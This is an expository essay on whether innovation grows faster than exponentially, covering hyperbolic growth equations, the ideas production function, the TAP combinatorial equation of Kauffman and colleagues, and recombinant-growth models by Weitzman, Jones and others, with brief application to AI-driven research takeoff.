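# Does Innovation Grow Faster Than Exponentially? Long-Run Evidence and Models of Technological Takeoff

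## Kinds of growth and how innovation is measured

Researchers who study long-run technological growth ask how fast societies invent things and whether the pace can keep rising. One family of models is based on the observation that inventors mostly make new things by combining old ones. Each invention adds new combinations to try, which makes further inventions come sooner, and in many versions of the model growth eventually becomes faster than any exponential. The history of population and economic output gives this idea some support, since both grew slowly for millennia and then rose sharply. The last century and a half in rich countries gives it much less support, since growth there has been roughly steady despite a huge expansion of research. The question now also matters in practice because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, which is the kind of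 feedback loop these models describe.

People who argue about how fast innovation grows often conflate claims of explosive growth in the number of possible combinations, the number of useful inventions, and economic output. The claim about combinations is almost a matter of arithmetic, since ten items allow 1,013 combinations of two or more and twenty allow more than a million. The claims about useful inventions and output are empirical, and either could be true without the other.

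### Linear, exponential, hyperbolic

Most of the models reduce to one equation, or to something near it:

dA/dt = k A^p

A is whatever is growing, dA/dt is its gain per year, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The feedback exponent p measures how strongly the size of A affects its own gains. Economists would call p an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Here the input is A and the output is A's yearly gain.

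If p is 0, A gains the same amount every year and growth is linear. If p is 1, the gain is proportional to A, the percentage rate stays constant, and growth is exponential. Values in between give growth faster than linear but slower than exponential (p = ½ gives a quadratic). If p is above 1, the percentage rate rises as A grows. This is super-exponential growth, and under this particular equation it always follows a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at some finite date t\*, called a finite-time singularity. For any p, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

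If p = 2, A starts at 1, and k is set so that A initially grows 1% a year, then A = 1/(1 − t/100). A reaches 2 in year 50, when it is growing 2% a year, then 4 in year 75 and 8 in year 87.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings together fit within 100 years, and A becomes infinite in year 100. A steady 1% exponential doubles about every 69 years and has reached only 2.7 by year 100. Early on, though, the two curves would be hard to tell apart in historical data, since in year 20 the hyperbola is at 1.25 and the exponential at 1.22.

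The power-law equation does not cover double-exponential growth, which is an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) considers this case using dA/dt = k A log A, where the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of A. Double-exponential growth eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date, because its doubling times shrink roughly in the pattern 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, and that series adds up to infinity.

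All the curves in this table start at a growth rate of 1% a year. (The double exponential starts from A = 2.718, because log A is zero at A = 1 and nothing would happen.)

| Growth | Equation | Years of first three doublings | Multiple of starting value in year 99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | dA/dt = k | 100, 300, 700 | 2.0 |
| Exponential | dA/dt = k A | 69, 139, 208 | 2.7 |
| Double-exponential | dA/dt = k A log A | 53, 87, 112 | 5.4 |
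| Hyperbolic (p = 2) | dA/dt = k A² | 50, 75, 87.5 | 100 |

A rising growth rate does not by itself imply a singularity. Ord describes a quantity that grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the quantity would eventually outgrow every exponential but would still be finite at any given time. Ord also argues that a feedback loop cannot produce a singularity if each round takes some minimum time, which he calls the generation time.

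Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The model must fail before the date t\*, but it can still be useful. An exponential describes the growth of a young bacterial colony well until the food runs low, and a hyperbola could likewise describe a period of history until growth follows a different pattern.

### Reading the shape off a chart

Writers on this subject often show a "hockey stick", a curve that lies nearly flat for a long time and then turns sharply upward. The shape is weak evidence of faster-than-exponential growth, because a plain exponential has it too. Something that grows 1% a year, compounded continuously, ends at about 22,000 times its starting size after 1,000 years. Halfway through, it has reached only 148 times, less than 1% of its final height, so on an ordinary chart the curve stays close to the axis for the first five centuries.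 The position of the bend depends on where the chart ends. If the chart stopped at year 500 and were rescaled, the same bend would appear 500 years earlier.

A logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples (1, 10, 100, 1,000), usually shows which kind of growth is present. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, linear growth flattens out, and super-exponential growth keeps curving upward. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) plots world output since 10,000 BCE this way, and the data bend well away from the best-fitting straight line.

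An upward bend on a logarithmic chart is ambiguous, because a single switch from a slow exponential to a fast one also bends the line once, and with few or noisy data points that kink can look like a curve. To check for a hyperbola specifically, one can also put the horizontal axis on a logarithmic scale of years remaining until t\*, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line. The weakness of this test is that someone has to pick t\* before drawing the chart. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, tried a series of dates on US patent counts and kept the one that fitted best.

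They also estimated p without needing t\*, by plotting the yearly gain against the existing stock on logarithmic axes and measuring the slope. The slope was about 1 for the industrial revolution, about ½ from then until around 1990, and between 1.5 and 2 from then until 2010. If p can change that much within one series, a curve fitted to one era won't reliably predict growth in the next.

Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the units. As Ord points out, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and the programs have improved exponentially on that measure. Taking logarithms can make super-exponential growth look slower, but it cannot remove a singularity, since a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity on the same date.

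### What is supposed to be growing

"Innovation" can mean the stock of distinct items that exist, the number of new items per year, the percentage growth of the stock, productivity, or total output. Models of combination are usually about the stock. In *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), for example, the number of distinct items grows slowly and then takes off. Researchers compare such models with whatever data are available. *The TAP equation* (2022) describes an equation that adds a share of all combinations of existing items at each step, and cites a study that applied the equation to GDP per head, the diversity of manufactured goods and the family tree of US patents. There's no reason to expect these different quantities to follow the same curve.

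Innovation can appear to speed up when measured by the number of new inventions each year, yet slow down when measured by the percentage growth of the total stock. Suppose a society has 1,000 kinds of tool and invents 100 more in the first year, then invents 10 more each year than it did the year before. Twenty years later it is inventing 300 a year, but the stock has grown to 4,900, so its annual growth rate has fallen from 10% to about 6%.

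Measured growth in patenting depends on what is counted. Applicants filed a record 3.9 million applications in 2025, up 6%, the fastest rise in nearly a decade, according to *World Intellectual Property Indicators* (2026), a yearly report from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. This total counts an invention once for each country where its owner seeks protection, so WIPO's *Patents highlights* also counts patent families, which group the filings for a single invention. Families rose from 0.95 million in 2008 to 2.17 million in 2022, or about 6% a year. Over the same years, China's families rose from about 166,000 to about 1.5 million, while the count for the rest of the world fell. Invention may have moved to China, or Chinese applicants may file more readily, but the totals alone can't distinguish the two.

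Productivity is even further from a count of items. Economists usually mean total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Connecting it to inventions requires deciding how much an invention is worth, and Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, acknowledge that even the units of ideas are troublesome. They follow a common convention in which each new idea raises productivity by a constant percentage. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, pictures this as a ladder in which each rung multiplies productivity by q, so that productivity is q^N after N rungs. If every rung adds 1% and inventors climb two a year, N grows linearly while productivity grows exponentially, at about 2% a year. If N itself grew exponentially, productivity would grow double-exponentially. If each new rung added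 less than the last, the number of inventions could grow explosively while productivity grew at an ordinary rate. A model that predicts only the number of items therefore predicts nothing about productivity without an assumption about their value.

Productivity may not even grow exponentially. Charles Jones puts growth in US output per person at a fairly stable 2% a year for the past 150 years. But *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence, across countries and periods, that total factor productivity grows by additions whose expected size does not depend on its current level. In the terms used above, p is 0. For example, an index that gains 2 points a year grows 2% at 100 but only 1% at 200. Both findings can hold because output per person also rises with other things, such as schooling.

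Growth in total output includes population growth. Roodman notes that most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so until then growth in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, came mostly from population growth. Output could accelerate for thousands of years with little change in living standards.

The same caution applies to AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level of performance, from capabilities, meaning what the best systems can do. Efficiency could accelerate while capabilities did not, for example if capabilities were approaching a ceiling.

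### The ideas production function

None of the equations so far mentions researchers. Economists bring them in with the ideas production function, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant measuring researchers' productivity. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds when more researchers work at the same time. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. At λ = ¾, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the yearly gain by about 1.7.

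The exponent β measures how fast new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ L^λ A^(−β). A fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing exponentially forever if β is 0, but if β is positive, the growth rate they can sustain falls as A rises. If β is greater than 1, even gains of a fixed absolute size get harder.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = ¾ and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole. At those values, keeping the growth rate steady while technology doubles takes about nine times as much research labour. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research labour, so if research labour grows 4% a year, technology grows 1.25% a year. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) calls the ratio λ/β the returns to research, r. Estimates of β depend on the assumed λ, since the two are hard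 to separate in data for a whole economy. β also varies enormously with the technology. Charles Jones reports about 3 for the US economy (taking λ = 1) and about 0.2 for the density of computer chips.

With research labour fixed, this is the earlier growth equation with p = 1 − β, and any positive β rules out even exponential growth. Things change if research labour grows along with technology. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A measures how efficiently it runs. Doubling A then doubles the research labour, L is proportional to A, and p becomes 1 + λ − β. That is above 1 whenever λ exceeds β, or in other words whenever r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p, which makes the papers easy to misread side by side.)

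Takeoff is the period in which AI progress, or economic growth as a result of AI, speeds up from its present pace to a much faster one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a speedup in which AI advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less.

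## The adjacent possible and its growth equation

The ideas production function treats technology as one quantity and leaves open how existing technology helps people make more of it. In combinatorial models, people make new technologies by combining existing ones. One such model, the TAP (Theory of the Adjacent Possible) equation, adds a share of all possible combinations at each step. In its most extreme form, the number of items grows from 2 to about 10^38 in four steps.

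### From molecules to goods

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, developed the idea of the adjacent possible in the book *Investigations* (2000), starting with chemistry. In the chapter *The Nonergodic Universe*, Kauffman uses "the actual" to mean all the kinds of organic molecule on and around the Earth. The adjacent possible consists of the molecules that do not exist there yet but that a single reaction could make from those that do. Each new molecule can take part in further reactions, so exploring the adjacent possible also enlarges it. Kauffman gives a rough count based only on pairs. If any two molecules can react in at least one way, the number of possible reactions is about the square of the number of kinds of molecule.

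In a later chapter, *The Persistently Innovative Econosphere*, Kauffman applies the idea to goods and services, whose number has grown from perhaps a dozen to a dozen million or more over the past million years or so. ProSocial World's *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (2025) illustrates the idea with early humans, who made a hafted axe by tying a stone hand axe to a stick with string. Similarly, the first passenger trains were carriages built like horse-drawn ones, set on rails behind a steam locomotive. Trains entered the adjacent possible only once steam engines existed.

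Kauffman expected limits on this expansion. A cell would soon poison itself if every new molecule set off a chain of further reactions. Cells survive because a new molecule usually triggers less than one new reaction. In the economy, the need to make money limits innovation, because innovating firms would go broke if something better replaced each product almost at once. "We gate our entry into the technological future," Kauffman wrote. In *Kauffman's Law*, Kauffman (2004) later proposed that the biosphere advances into the adjacent possible at the fastest rate it can sustain. He suggested that a similar law might hold for technology, but said he was very unsure.

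The equation came 18 years after the book and does not include this brake. *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (Diamond, 2026), a critique of the theory, traces the steps in between, including a 2015 paper in which Kauffman, the economist Roger Koppl and others applied the idea to economic goods and gave entrepreneurs and institutions a central place. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues then turned the idea into mathematics in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018). They wanted to explain the Industrial Revolution without appealing to anything special about England, such as its institutions or culture. They argued that people had been tinkering in the same way for hundreds of thousands of years, and that this was bound to produce a long quiet period followed by a sudden takeoff.

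### The terms of the equation

Marina Cortês, Kauffman and two other physicists use a general form of the equation in *The TAP equation*:

M(t+1) = (1 − μ) M(t) + Σ α_i C(M(t), i)

The sum runs over every possible size of combination, i, up to the number of items that exist.

- M(t) is the number of distinct kinds of item at step t.
- μ is the loss rate, the share of existing items that drop out at each step, as buggies and stables did after the car arrived.
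- C(M, i) is the number of different sets of i items that one can pick from M. Five items give 10 pairs, 10 triples, 5 sets of four and 1 set of five.
- α_i is the success coefficient, the share of i-item sets that yield a new item in one step.

The published versions differ in detail. Cortês and colleagues mostly start the sum at i = 2, while Koppl and colleagues start it at i = 1 to include modifications of a single good, such as those American axe makers made in the 17th and 18th centuries. Koppl and colleagues also multiply all the coefficients by a common probability P, set α_i to zero for sets of more than four goods, and leave out μ because their equation describes the net gain.

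Koppl and colleagues also count only goods that add value. They therefore calculate the number of useful innovations directly from the number of possible combinations, using only the assumption that a fixed share of combinations succeeds.

Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues later expanded the model to book length in *Explaining Technology* (2023) and compared it with world GDP and patent records. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) takes the equation back to chemistry, using it as a crude model of how the variety of molecules in the universe grew.

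### From 2 to 10^38

The simplest case has no losses and α = 1, so every combination of two or more items succeeds. Two items, A and B, have one combination, AB, which brings the total to three. Three items form four such combinations, which brings it to seven. In general M items become 2^M − 1, and the sequence runs

2, 3, 7, 127, about 10^38

The number after that has more than 10^37 digits.

Some of this is double counting, because the second step combines A with B again and adds AB a second time. When Cortês and colleagues subtract what the previous step had already made, the sequence becomes 2, 3, 6, 59, 6 × 10^17, so the repeats make little difference to the overall pattern. They found no equally simple correction for the case where only some combinations succeed, because that would require tracking which items people had actually made.

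### How long the quiet period lasts

With smaller values of α, the equation produces a hockey stick. To estimate when the steep part comes, suppose that α is the same for combinations of all sizes and that no items drop out. M items form 2^M sets, of which one is empty and M contain a single item, so the gain per step is α(2^M − M − 1). If the process starts with M₀ items, the first new item takes about 1/(α(2^M₀ − M₀ − 1)) steps to arrive.

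That one item more than doubles the number of combinations. All the old combinations are still there, each of them now has a twin that also includes the new item, and the new item can pair with each of the M₀ old ones. The next item therefore takes at most half as long, the one after it at most half as long again, and so on. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, infinitely many items would arrive within about

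2 / (α(2^M₀ − M₀ − 1)) steps.

This is the blow-up time. M never reaches infinity in the equation itself, because each step adds a finite number. In their simulations, Cortês and colleagues therefore used the first step at which M passed 10 billion as the blow-up time.

| Starting items M₀ | α | Estimated steps | Simulated steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 200 | 85 |
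| 2 | 0.0001 | 20,000 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 20 | 20 |

The estimate is accurate to within a factor of about 2.5, except where the explosion is nearly immediate, because the process still needs a few whole steps. For M₀ = 2 and α = 0.01, the estimate is 200 steps, but the simulation takes only 85. Part of the gap arises because the estimate assumes that each new item doubles the number of combinations, while going from two items to three raises it from 1 to 4. Adding up the exact waits for each item corrects this and gives about 141 steps. The rest of the gap arises because the simulation lets M take fractional values such as 2.5, so growth speeds up before the third item is complete, whereas real inventors can't build on half an invention.

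The length of the quiet period is very sensitive to α and the number of starting items, M₀. Cutting α a hundredfold makes the period about a hundred times longer, and each extra starting item cuts it by more than half. Neither input is easy to observe. ProSocial World, which is enthusiastic about the theory, concedes that nobody can know exactly how many technologies existed at any past date. The equation predicts a takeoff, but dating it requires choosing values for both inputs.

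### Harder combinations

It's presumably harder to make something useful from ten things than from two. To allow for this, Cortês and colleagues divide the success rate by a constant a for each additional ingredient, so that α_i = α/a^(i−1). The sum still has an exact form, but its fastest-growing part is now (1 + 1/a)^M instead of 2^M. If a is 100, the number of successful combinations eventually doubles with every 70 new items, rather than with each one. This growth is much slower but still exponential in M, which is itself growing.

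The penalty therefore delays the blow-up but does not prevent it. Starting from 2 items with α = 1, blow-up takes 5 steps with no penalty, 18 with a = 10, 144 with a = 100, and 1,392 with a = 1,000. The delay grows roughly in proportion to a.

The penalty is gentler in the 2018 model, where Koppl and colleagues make the success rate inversely proportional to the square of i. A set of four goods therefore succeeds one sixteenth as often as the modification of a single good. But 50 goods, one of their starting values, form 230,300 sets of four. At those rates, sets of four supply about 85% of all new goods from the start, so the cutoff at four affects the pace of growth more than the penalty does.

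### Losses and luck

Losses change the outcome only if they are large at the start. Existing items disappear in proportion to M while new ones arrive faster than in proportion to M, so there is a critical loss rate at which the two balance:

μ_critical = α(2^M₀ − M₀ − 1)/M₀

If the loss rate is above a critical value, the collection shrinks to nothing, and if it is below that value, the collection still blows up. Starting with 2 items and α = 0.01, the critical rate is 0.005. Cortês and colleagues tried to hold the process near that balance and found it very hard. A loss rate of 0.004 delayed blow-up from 85 steps to 167, and even 0.004999 delayed it only to 686. Starting with 10 items, the critical rate is slightly above 1, so no possible loss rate could stop the growth.

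The constant loss rate μ may poorly describe how technologies disappear, because it doesn't depend on the number of arrivals and so can't represent new technologies displacing old ones. In Kauffman's example, the arrival of the car eliminated the buggy, the stable and the smithy. If each new item displaced one old item on average, the total would never grow, however many combinations were available.

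All the versions so far are also deterministic, so the same starting point always gives the same history. Mike Steel, Wim Hordijk and Kauffman added chance in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*. Items arrive one at a time. In any short interval, each set of i items has a small probability, proportional to α_i, of producing something new, and each item has a small probability, proportional to μ, of vanishing. If no items vanish, the average wait for the next item when there are n is 1/λ_n, where λ_n is the total rate at which all possible combinations produce new items. The mean time to blow-up is the sum of these waits from the starting number up to infinity, which is finite because λ_n eventually grows at least as fast as n².

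Steel and colleagues' worked example starts with 10 items and sets α_i = 0.01^i, which gives λ_n = 1.01^n − 1. The mean time to blow-up is 241.73 units, with a standard deviation of 12.26. By the same formula, going from 10 items to 100 takes about 195 of those units, and going from 100 to infinity takes only about 47. In ten simulations limited to sets of four, reaching 5,000 items took about 250 units on average.

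They also proved that with losses, the collection must eventually either explode or die out completely, and that the expected time until one of these happens is finite. With μ = 0.01 in the same example, seven of ten simulated runs exploded and three died out. The odds were close to even because 10 items produce new ones at a rate of about 0.105 per unit of time and lose old ones at a rate of 0.1. Once a run had about 100 items, it exploded quickly. The average number of items over all possible histories is useless as a forecast. It is infinite at any time after the start, because there is always some tiny probability that the process has already exploded.

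### When only pairs combine

The TAP equation produces vast numbers because it counts sets of every size, but growth is explosive even if only pairs can combine. M items then have M(M − 1)/2 combinations, so the gain grows roughly with the square of M. With α = 1, the sequence is 2, 3, 6, 21, 231, 26,796. These numbers are far smaller than 10^38, but they still grow faster than any exponential.

The mean time to blow-up is the sum of the average waits for each new item. With n items, the average wait for the next one is 2/(α n(n − 1)), which equals (2/α) × (1/(n − 1) − 1/n). When the waits are added from n = M₀ upward, each −1/n cancels with the 1/n in the next term, leaving 2/(α(M₀ − 1)). Starting from two items with α = 1, the mean time is exactly 2, the value Steel and colleagues give.

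In continuous time, each version corresponds to a value of the feedback exponent p, at least once M is large.

| Combinations allowed | Gain grows like | Feedback exponent p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modifications of single items | M | 1 (exponential) |
| Pairs | M² | 2 (hyperbolic) |
| Sets of up to four | M⁴ | 4 (hyperbolic) |
| Sets of every size, equal α | 2^M | 0.69 M, so it keeps rising |

Growth therefore follows the ordinary hyperbola with p = 2 when only pairs of items can combine. When sets of every size can combine, p rises with the number of items, from about 7 with 10 items to about 69 with 100.

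Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) derived the growth curves for both cases in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*. With pairs, the number of items follows a hyperbola. With sets of every size, the rate at which new items appear follows a hyperbola, and the number of items rises only as the logarithm of 1/(t\* − t). Suppose both versions start with 10 items and have the same blow-up date. When a thousandth of the time remains, the version with pairs has roughly 10,000 items. The version with sets of every size has only about 20, because nearly all of its growth comes in the last instant.

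If a count rises along a hyperbola for centuries, that fits the version with pairs and would be evidence against the version with all combinations. Bellina and colleagues use pairs to model world population and all combinations to model lists of milestones in the history of the universe and of life. They criticise earlier writers for attributing both hyperbolas to the same process.

### An explosion without warning

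For some kinds of item, modification is far more common than combination. Cortês and colleagues point out that dogs evolve through mutation and breeding with other dogs, never by merging their genome with that of a plant they have chewed. Their two-scale version of the equation gives modifications a high success rate, α₁, and combinations a much lower one, α. Early growth is then exponential, at a rate of α₁ minus any losses, until there are enough items for combinations to account for most of the growth.

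In their example α₁ is 0.01 and α is one in a million. The collection grows by 1% a step for about 200 steps and then explodes at around step 210, when it has only 17 items. At step 160 there are about 10 items, and combinations account for 1% of the new ones. The growth rate measured at that point would be 1.01% instead of 1%, a difference too small to detect in any historical data series. Cortês and colleagues conclude that it is essentially impossible to predict the timing of such an explosion before it has begun.

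A century of smooth exponential growth therefore can't show whether an explosion is ahead, because the two-scale model produces the same record shortly before it explodes. The record isn't evidence for the two-scale model either, since a plain exponential explains it with fewer assumptions. Records of how new items arise may give an earlier warning. In this example, the share of new items that come from combination rises from 1% at step 160 to about 10% at step 195, well before the change is visible in the total.

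### The assumptions behind the explosion

The model doesn't limit which combinations people can try, or how often. Any item can combine with any other, as though every inventor knew of everything in existence, and a combination that fails at one step can be tried again at the next. With two items and α = 0.01, there is only one combination, and growth takes a long time to start because people try it about a hundred times before it works. If they could try each combination only once, the process would have a 99% chance of stopping there. Ten items with the same α would yield about ten successes in the first round, and growth would explode at once. The hockey stick's long, flat start therefore depends on people repeating failed combinations with an unchanged chance of success, which is plausible for Stone Age tinkering but less so for engineers who write down what didn't work.

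The success rates, P and the α_i, are also constant. Diamond objects that they must depend on things like patents, regulation, funding, scientific knowledge and the perseverance of inventors, and that the modellers hold them fixed because they wouldn't get a hockey stick otherwise. Koppl and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They accept that seizure of property discourages invention and lowers P, but argue that even a very low P eventually leads to takeoff. Diamond replies that bad enough institutions could push the success rates to zero.

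I think each side is right about a different kind of change in P. If P fluctuates but stays above some minimum, takeoff still comes, but at a different date. The result fails if success rates fall systematically as items accumulate. In the version with pairs, a success rate proportional to 1/M would turn the hyperbola into an exponential, and one proportional to 1/M² would make growth linear. With sets of every size, the success rate would have to halve with each new item to make growth linear. The equation doesn't determine whether real success rates behave like this, so the claim that takeoff was inevitable has to be tested by measuring them.

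Finally, the equation assumes that testing takes no time or effort. At M = 127, it has people test about 10^38 combinations in a single step. If all eight billion people on Earth tested one combination per second for a year, they would test about 2.5 × 10^17, not quite all the combinations of 58 items. The same effort would cover every pair among roughly 700 million items. The version with all combinations would therefore reach a limit on testing almost immediately, while the version with pairs could run for a long time first. Once testing reached a fixed ceiling, a constant success rate would give the same number of new items each year, and growth would be linear.

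Cortês and colleagues mention a version in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions people can create and test, but leave it for future work. Andrecut (2023), in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, criticises the original for assuming unlimited resources and builds a model with two limits. The number of items can't exceed a maximum, and making new items uses up a resource, such as energy or human capital, that replenishes over time. Andrecut runs three simulations with the same rule for combining items but different replenishment rates. At a rate of 0.2, growth still follows a hockey-stick curve, then levels off. At 0.1, each burst of innovation depletes the resource, innovation falls until the resource recovers, and the cycle repeats. At 0.075, the resource replenishes too slowly, and innovation collapses after a brief rise. Andrecut chose these rates for illustration and did not fit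 them to any economy.

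## Other models of innovation by recombination

In the TAP equation, a fixed share of all possible combinations succeeds, so the number of new items explodes along with the number of combinations. Other models count combinations the same way but distinguish possible, tested and useful ones. A combination is possible as soon as its parts exist. Someone then has to test it, which may take time and money, and it is useful only if it adds something to what people already have. The numbers of tested and useful combinations can grow at ordinary rates even while the number of possible ones explodes.

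### Testing costs money

The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared inventing to the work of an agricultural research station, which breeds new plants by crossing existing ones. He argued that potential ideas are abundant, and that the ultimate limit on growth is people's capacity to turn them into usable ones. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate his model in roughly these steps:

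1. A society has A ideas, which form A(A − 1)/2 pairs.
2. In each period researchers consider only the H pairs that have just become possible. Each pair gets one trial, whereas in the TAP equation people keep retrying failures.
3. Society spends a share s of its output Y on research, so each new pair gets sY/H.
4. A pair turns into a useful idea with probability π(sY/H). This is zero if nobody spends anything, rises with spending at a diminishing rate, and never exceeds 1.
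5. Useful ideas raise output, which pays for more research in the next period.

The number of new ideas is therefore H × π(sY/H). While H is small, researchers can afford to investigate every pair thoroughly, and growth accelerates as the pairs multiply. But H soon outgrows output, and the money available per pair shrinks towards zero. At very low spending, the chance of success is roughly proportional to spending, with some constant c. The number of new ideas becomes

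H × c × sY/H = c s Y

and H cancels out. For example, suppose the research budget is $1 billion and a pair that gets x million dollars succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−x/100). Ten pairs yield 6.3 useful ideas on average, a hundred yield 9.5, a thousand yield 9.95, and a million yield 10.0. Beyond the first few hundred pairs, only a bigger budget produces noticeably more ideas.

Output in this model doubles when ideas and capital both double. New ideas are proportional to output, so in the long run they are proportional to existing ideas, which makes growth exponential.

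The economist Matt Clancy works through a simpler version in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. Society starts with 100 ideas, 1% of pairs are useful, and testing a pair costs $1 million. The 4,950 initial pairs yield 49 new ideas, the next round yields 61, and growth looks roughly exponential for a few rounds. In the fifth round there are fewer than 2 million new pairs, which the US could test for less than 10% of its 2020 GDP of $21 trillion. In the sixth there are more than 150 million, but the entire GDP would pay for only 21 million tests, so from then on the budget limits how fast new ideas are found.

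Exponential growth also requires the cost of a useful idea to level off. According to Clancy, Weitzman also considered cases where growth can halt because ideas get progressively harder to combine, and cases where there can be a singularity because they get easier to combine.

Tsur and Zemel let society choose how much to spend on research, whereas Weitzman had assumed a fixed share. They found that steady growth then also requires the long-run return on capital to exceed the rate at which people discount the future, and the economy to start with enough capital. An economy that starts with too little eventually stagnates, however many pairs its ideas could form. This is a serious difference from the model of Koppl and colleagues, in which takeoff always comes eventually.

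Tsur and Zemel's result also depends on holding the workforce constant. In their worked example, a larger workforce raises the long-run return on capital, which raises the growth rate. If capital earns a third of income, doubling the workforce raises the return by about 59%. A steadily growing workforce would therefore make growth accelerate. Growth in rich countries has been roughly steady while their research workforces expanded enormously, so the cost of a useful idea has probably risen. This form of the model leaves out that increase.

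### Only the best recipe counts

Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) models innovation as the search for better ideas, whereas in Weitzman's model every useful idea adds to the same stock. A light bulb, for example, is valuable mainly because it gives better light than a candle, rather than because it is a second source of light. In Jones's model, a recipe can include or leave out each of M ingredients, so there are 2^M recipes. Most are useless, and Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof that most combinations must be "like chicken ice cream". The quality of each recipe is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and the economy uses only the best one found so far.

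To see how fast the best recipe improves, suppose people have tested K recipes. The chance that the next one beats them all is about 1/K, just as, in a stable climate, the chance of a record temperature after K days is about 1/K. The quality of the best recipe, Z, is therefore roughly the level that a share 1/K of all recipes exceed. If quality has an exponential tail, the share of recipes better than Z is e^(−Z). Setting this equal to 1/K gives

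Z = ln K

With M ingredients there are K = 2^M possible recipes, and the best one has quality M × ln 2, or about 0.69 M. The best quality therefore grows only in proportion to the number of ingredients, even though the number of recipes grows exponentially.

Suppose people have tested every recipe from 40 ingredients and then add one more ingredient. They get 1.1 trillion new recipes to test. Testing them all sets only about 0.69 new records on average, and each record beats the previous one by an average of 1 unit, so the expected gain is about 0.69 units. When people went from 10 ingredients to 11, they had only 1,024 new recipes, but the expected gain was about the same.

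The result depends on how thin the tail is. This table gives the approximate quality of the best recipe under four distributions. A lognormal variable is one whose logarithm is normally distributed. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model lifespans, has a thinner tail than the normal.

| Ingredients | Recipes | Exponential | Normal | Lognormal | Gompertz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
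| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 22 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 13.9 | 4.8 | 117 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 27.7 | 7.0 | 1,150 | 3.4 |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 55.5 | 10.2 | 27,000 | 4.0 |

If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, each row comes a fixed time after the one above. With an exponential tail, quality then grows exponentially. With a normal tail, it also grows exponentially in the long run, but at half the rate. With a lognormal tail, the growth rate of quality keeps rising, and with a Gompertz tail, quality grows only linearly.

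The number of ingredients grows exponentially in this model because the number of researchers does. Jones applies the ideas production function to ingredients. If λ/β is ½ and the number of researchers grows 4% a year, ingredients grow 2% a year in the long run. Productivity then grows 2% a year with an exponential tail and 1% with a normal one. If the number of researchers stopped growing, exponential growth would eventually stop.

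Nobody has observed the distribution of all possible recipes, so the choice of tail is hard to defend directly. Clancy suggests that a normal distribution is reasonable if a technology's quality is something like an average of many random influences. But if the influences multiply each other, the same reasoning leads to a lognormal distribution, and growth explodes. Jones's evidence is indirect. His model implies a rising flow of valuable new ideas, which fits the growth in patents and academic papers better than the constant flow implied by an older model by Samuel Kortum, which has much thicker tails.

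The model also assumes that sorting through recipes takes no time or effort. Jones replies that people can dismiss most bad ideas immediately, as chess grandmasters do with bad lines of play, and that only the good ones take time to evaluate. This is plausible up to a point, but a billion people each sorting a billion recipes a second would need more than 10^19 years to get through the recipes from 150 ingredients. To find the best recipe, researchers would have to rule out nearly all the others without considering them individually.

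### Obsolete parts and repeat discoveries

*On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) presents a model in which testing is also free, but inventors gradually stop using old inventions. An invention's age, a, is the number of inventions that have come after it.

In one version, the chance that inventors reuse an invention falls as a^(−γ). If γ is ½, an invention that a hundred others have followed has a tenth of the weight of a brand-new one. It never drops out completely. Adding up the weights of all M inventions gives an effective stock that grows like M^(1−γ), as long as γ is below 1. If each new invention combines i existing ones, the feedback exponent is

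p = i(1 − γ)

and there is a singularity only if this exceeds 1. With pairs, γ must be below ½, and with sets of three it must be below ⅔. At exactly ½, pairs produce ordinary exponential growth.

In the other version, the chance of reuse falls exponentially, as e^(−γa). The effective stock then never exceeds 1/γ, however many inventions there are, so the number of new inventions per year levels off and growth becomes linear. Solé and colleagues call the growing mass of obsolete inventions a "black hole".

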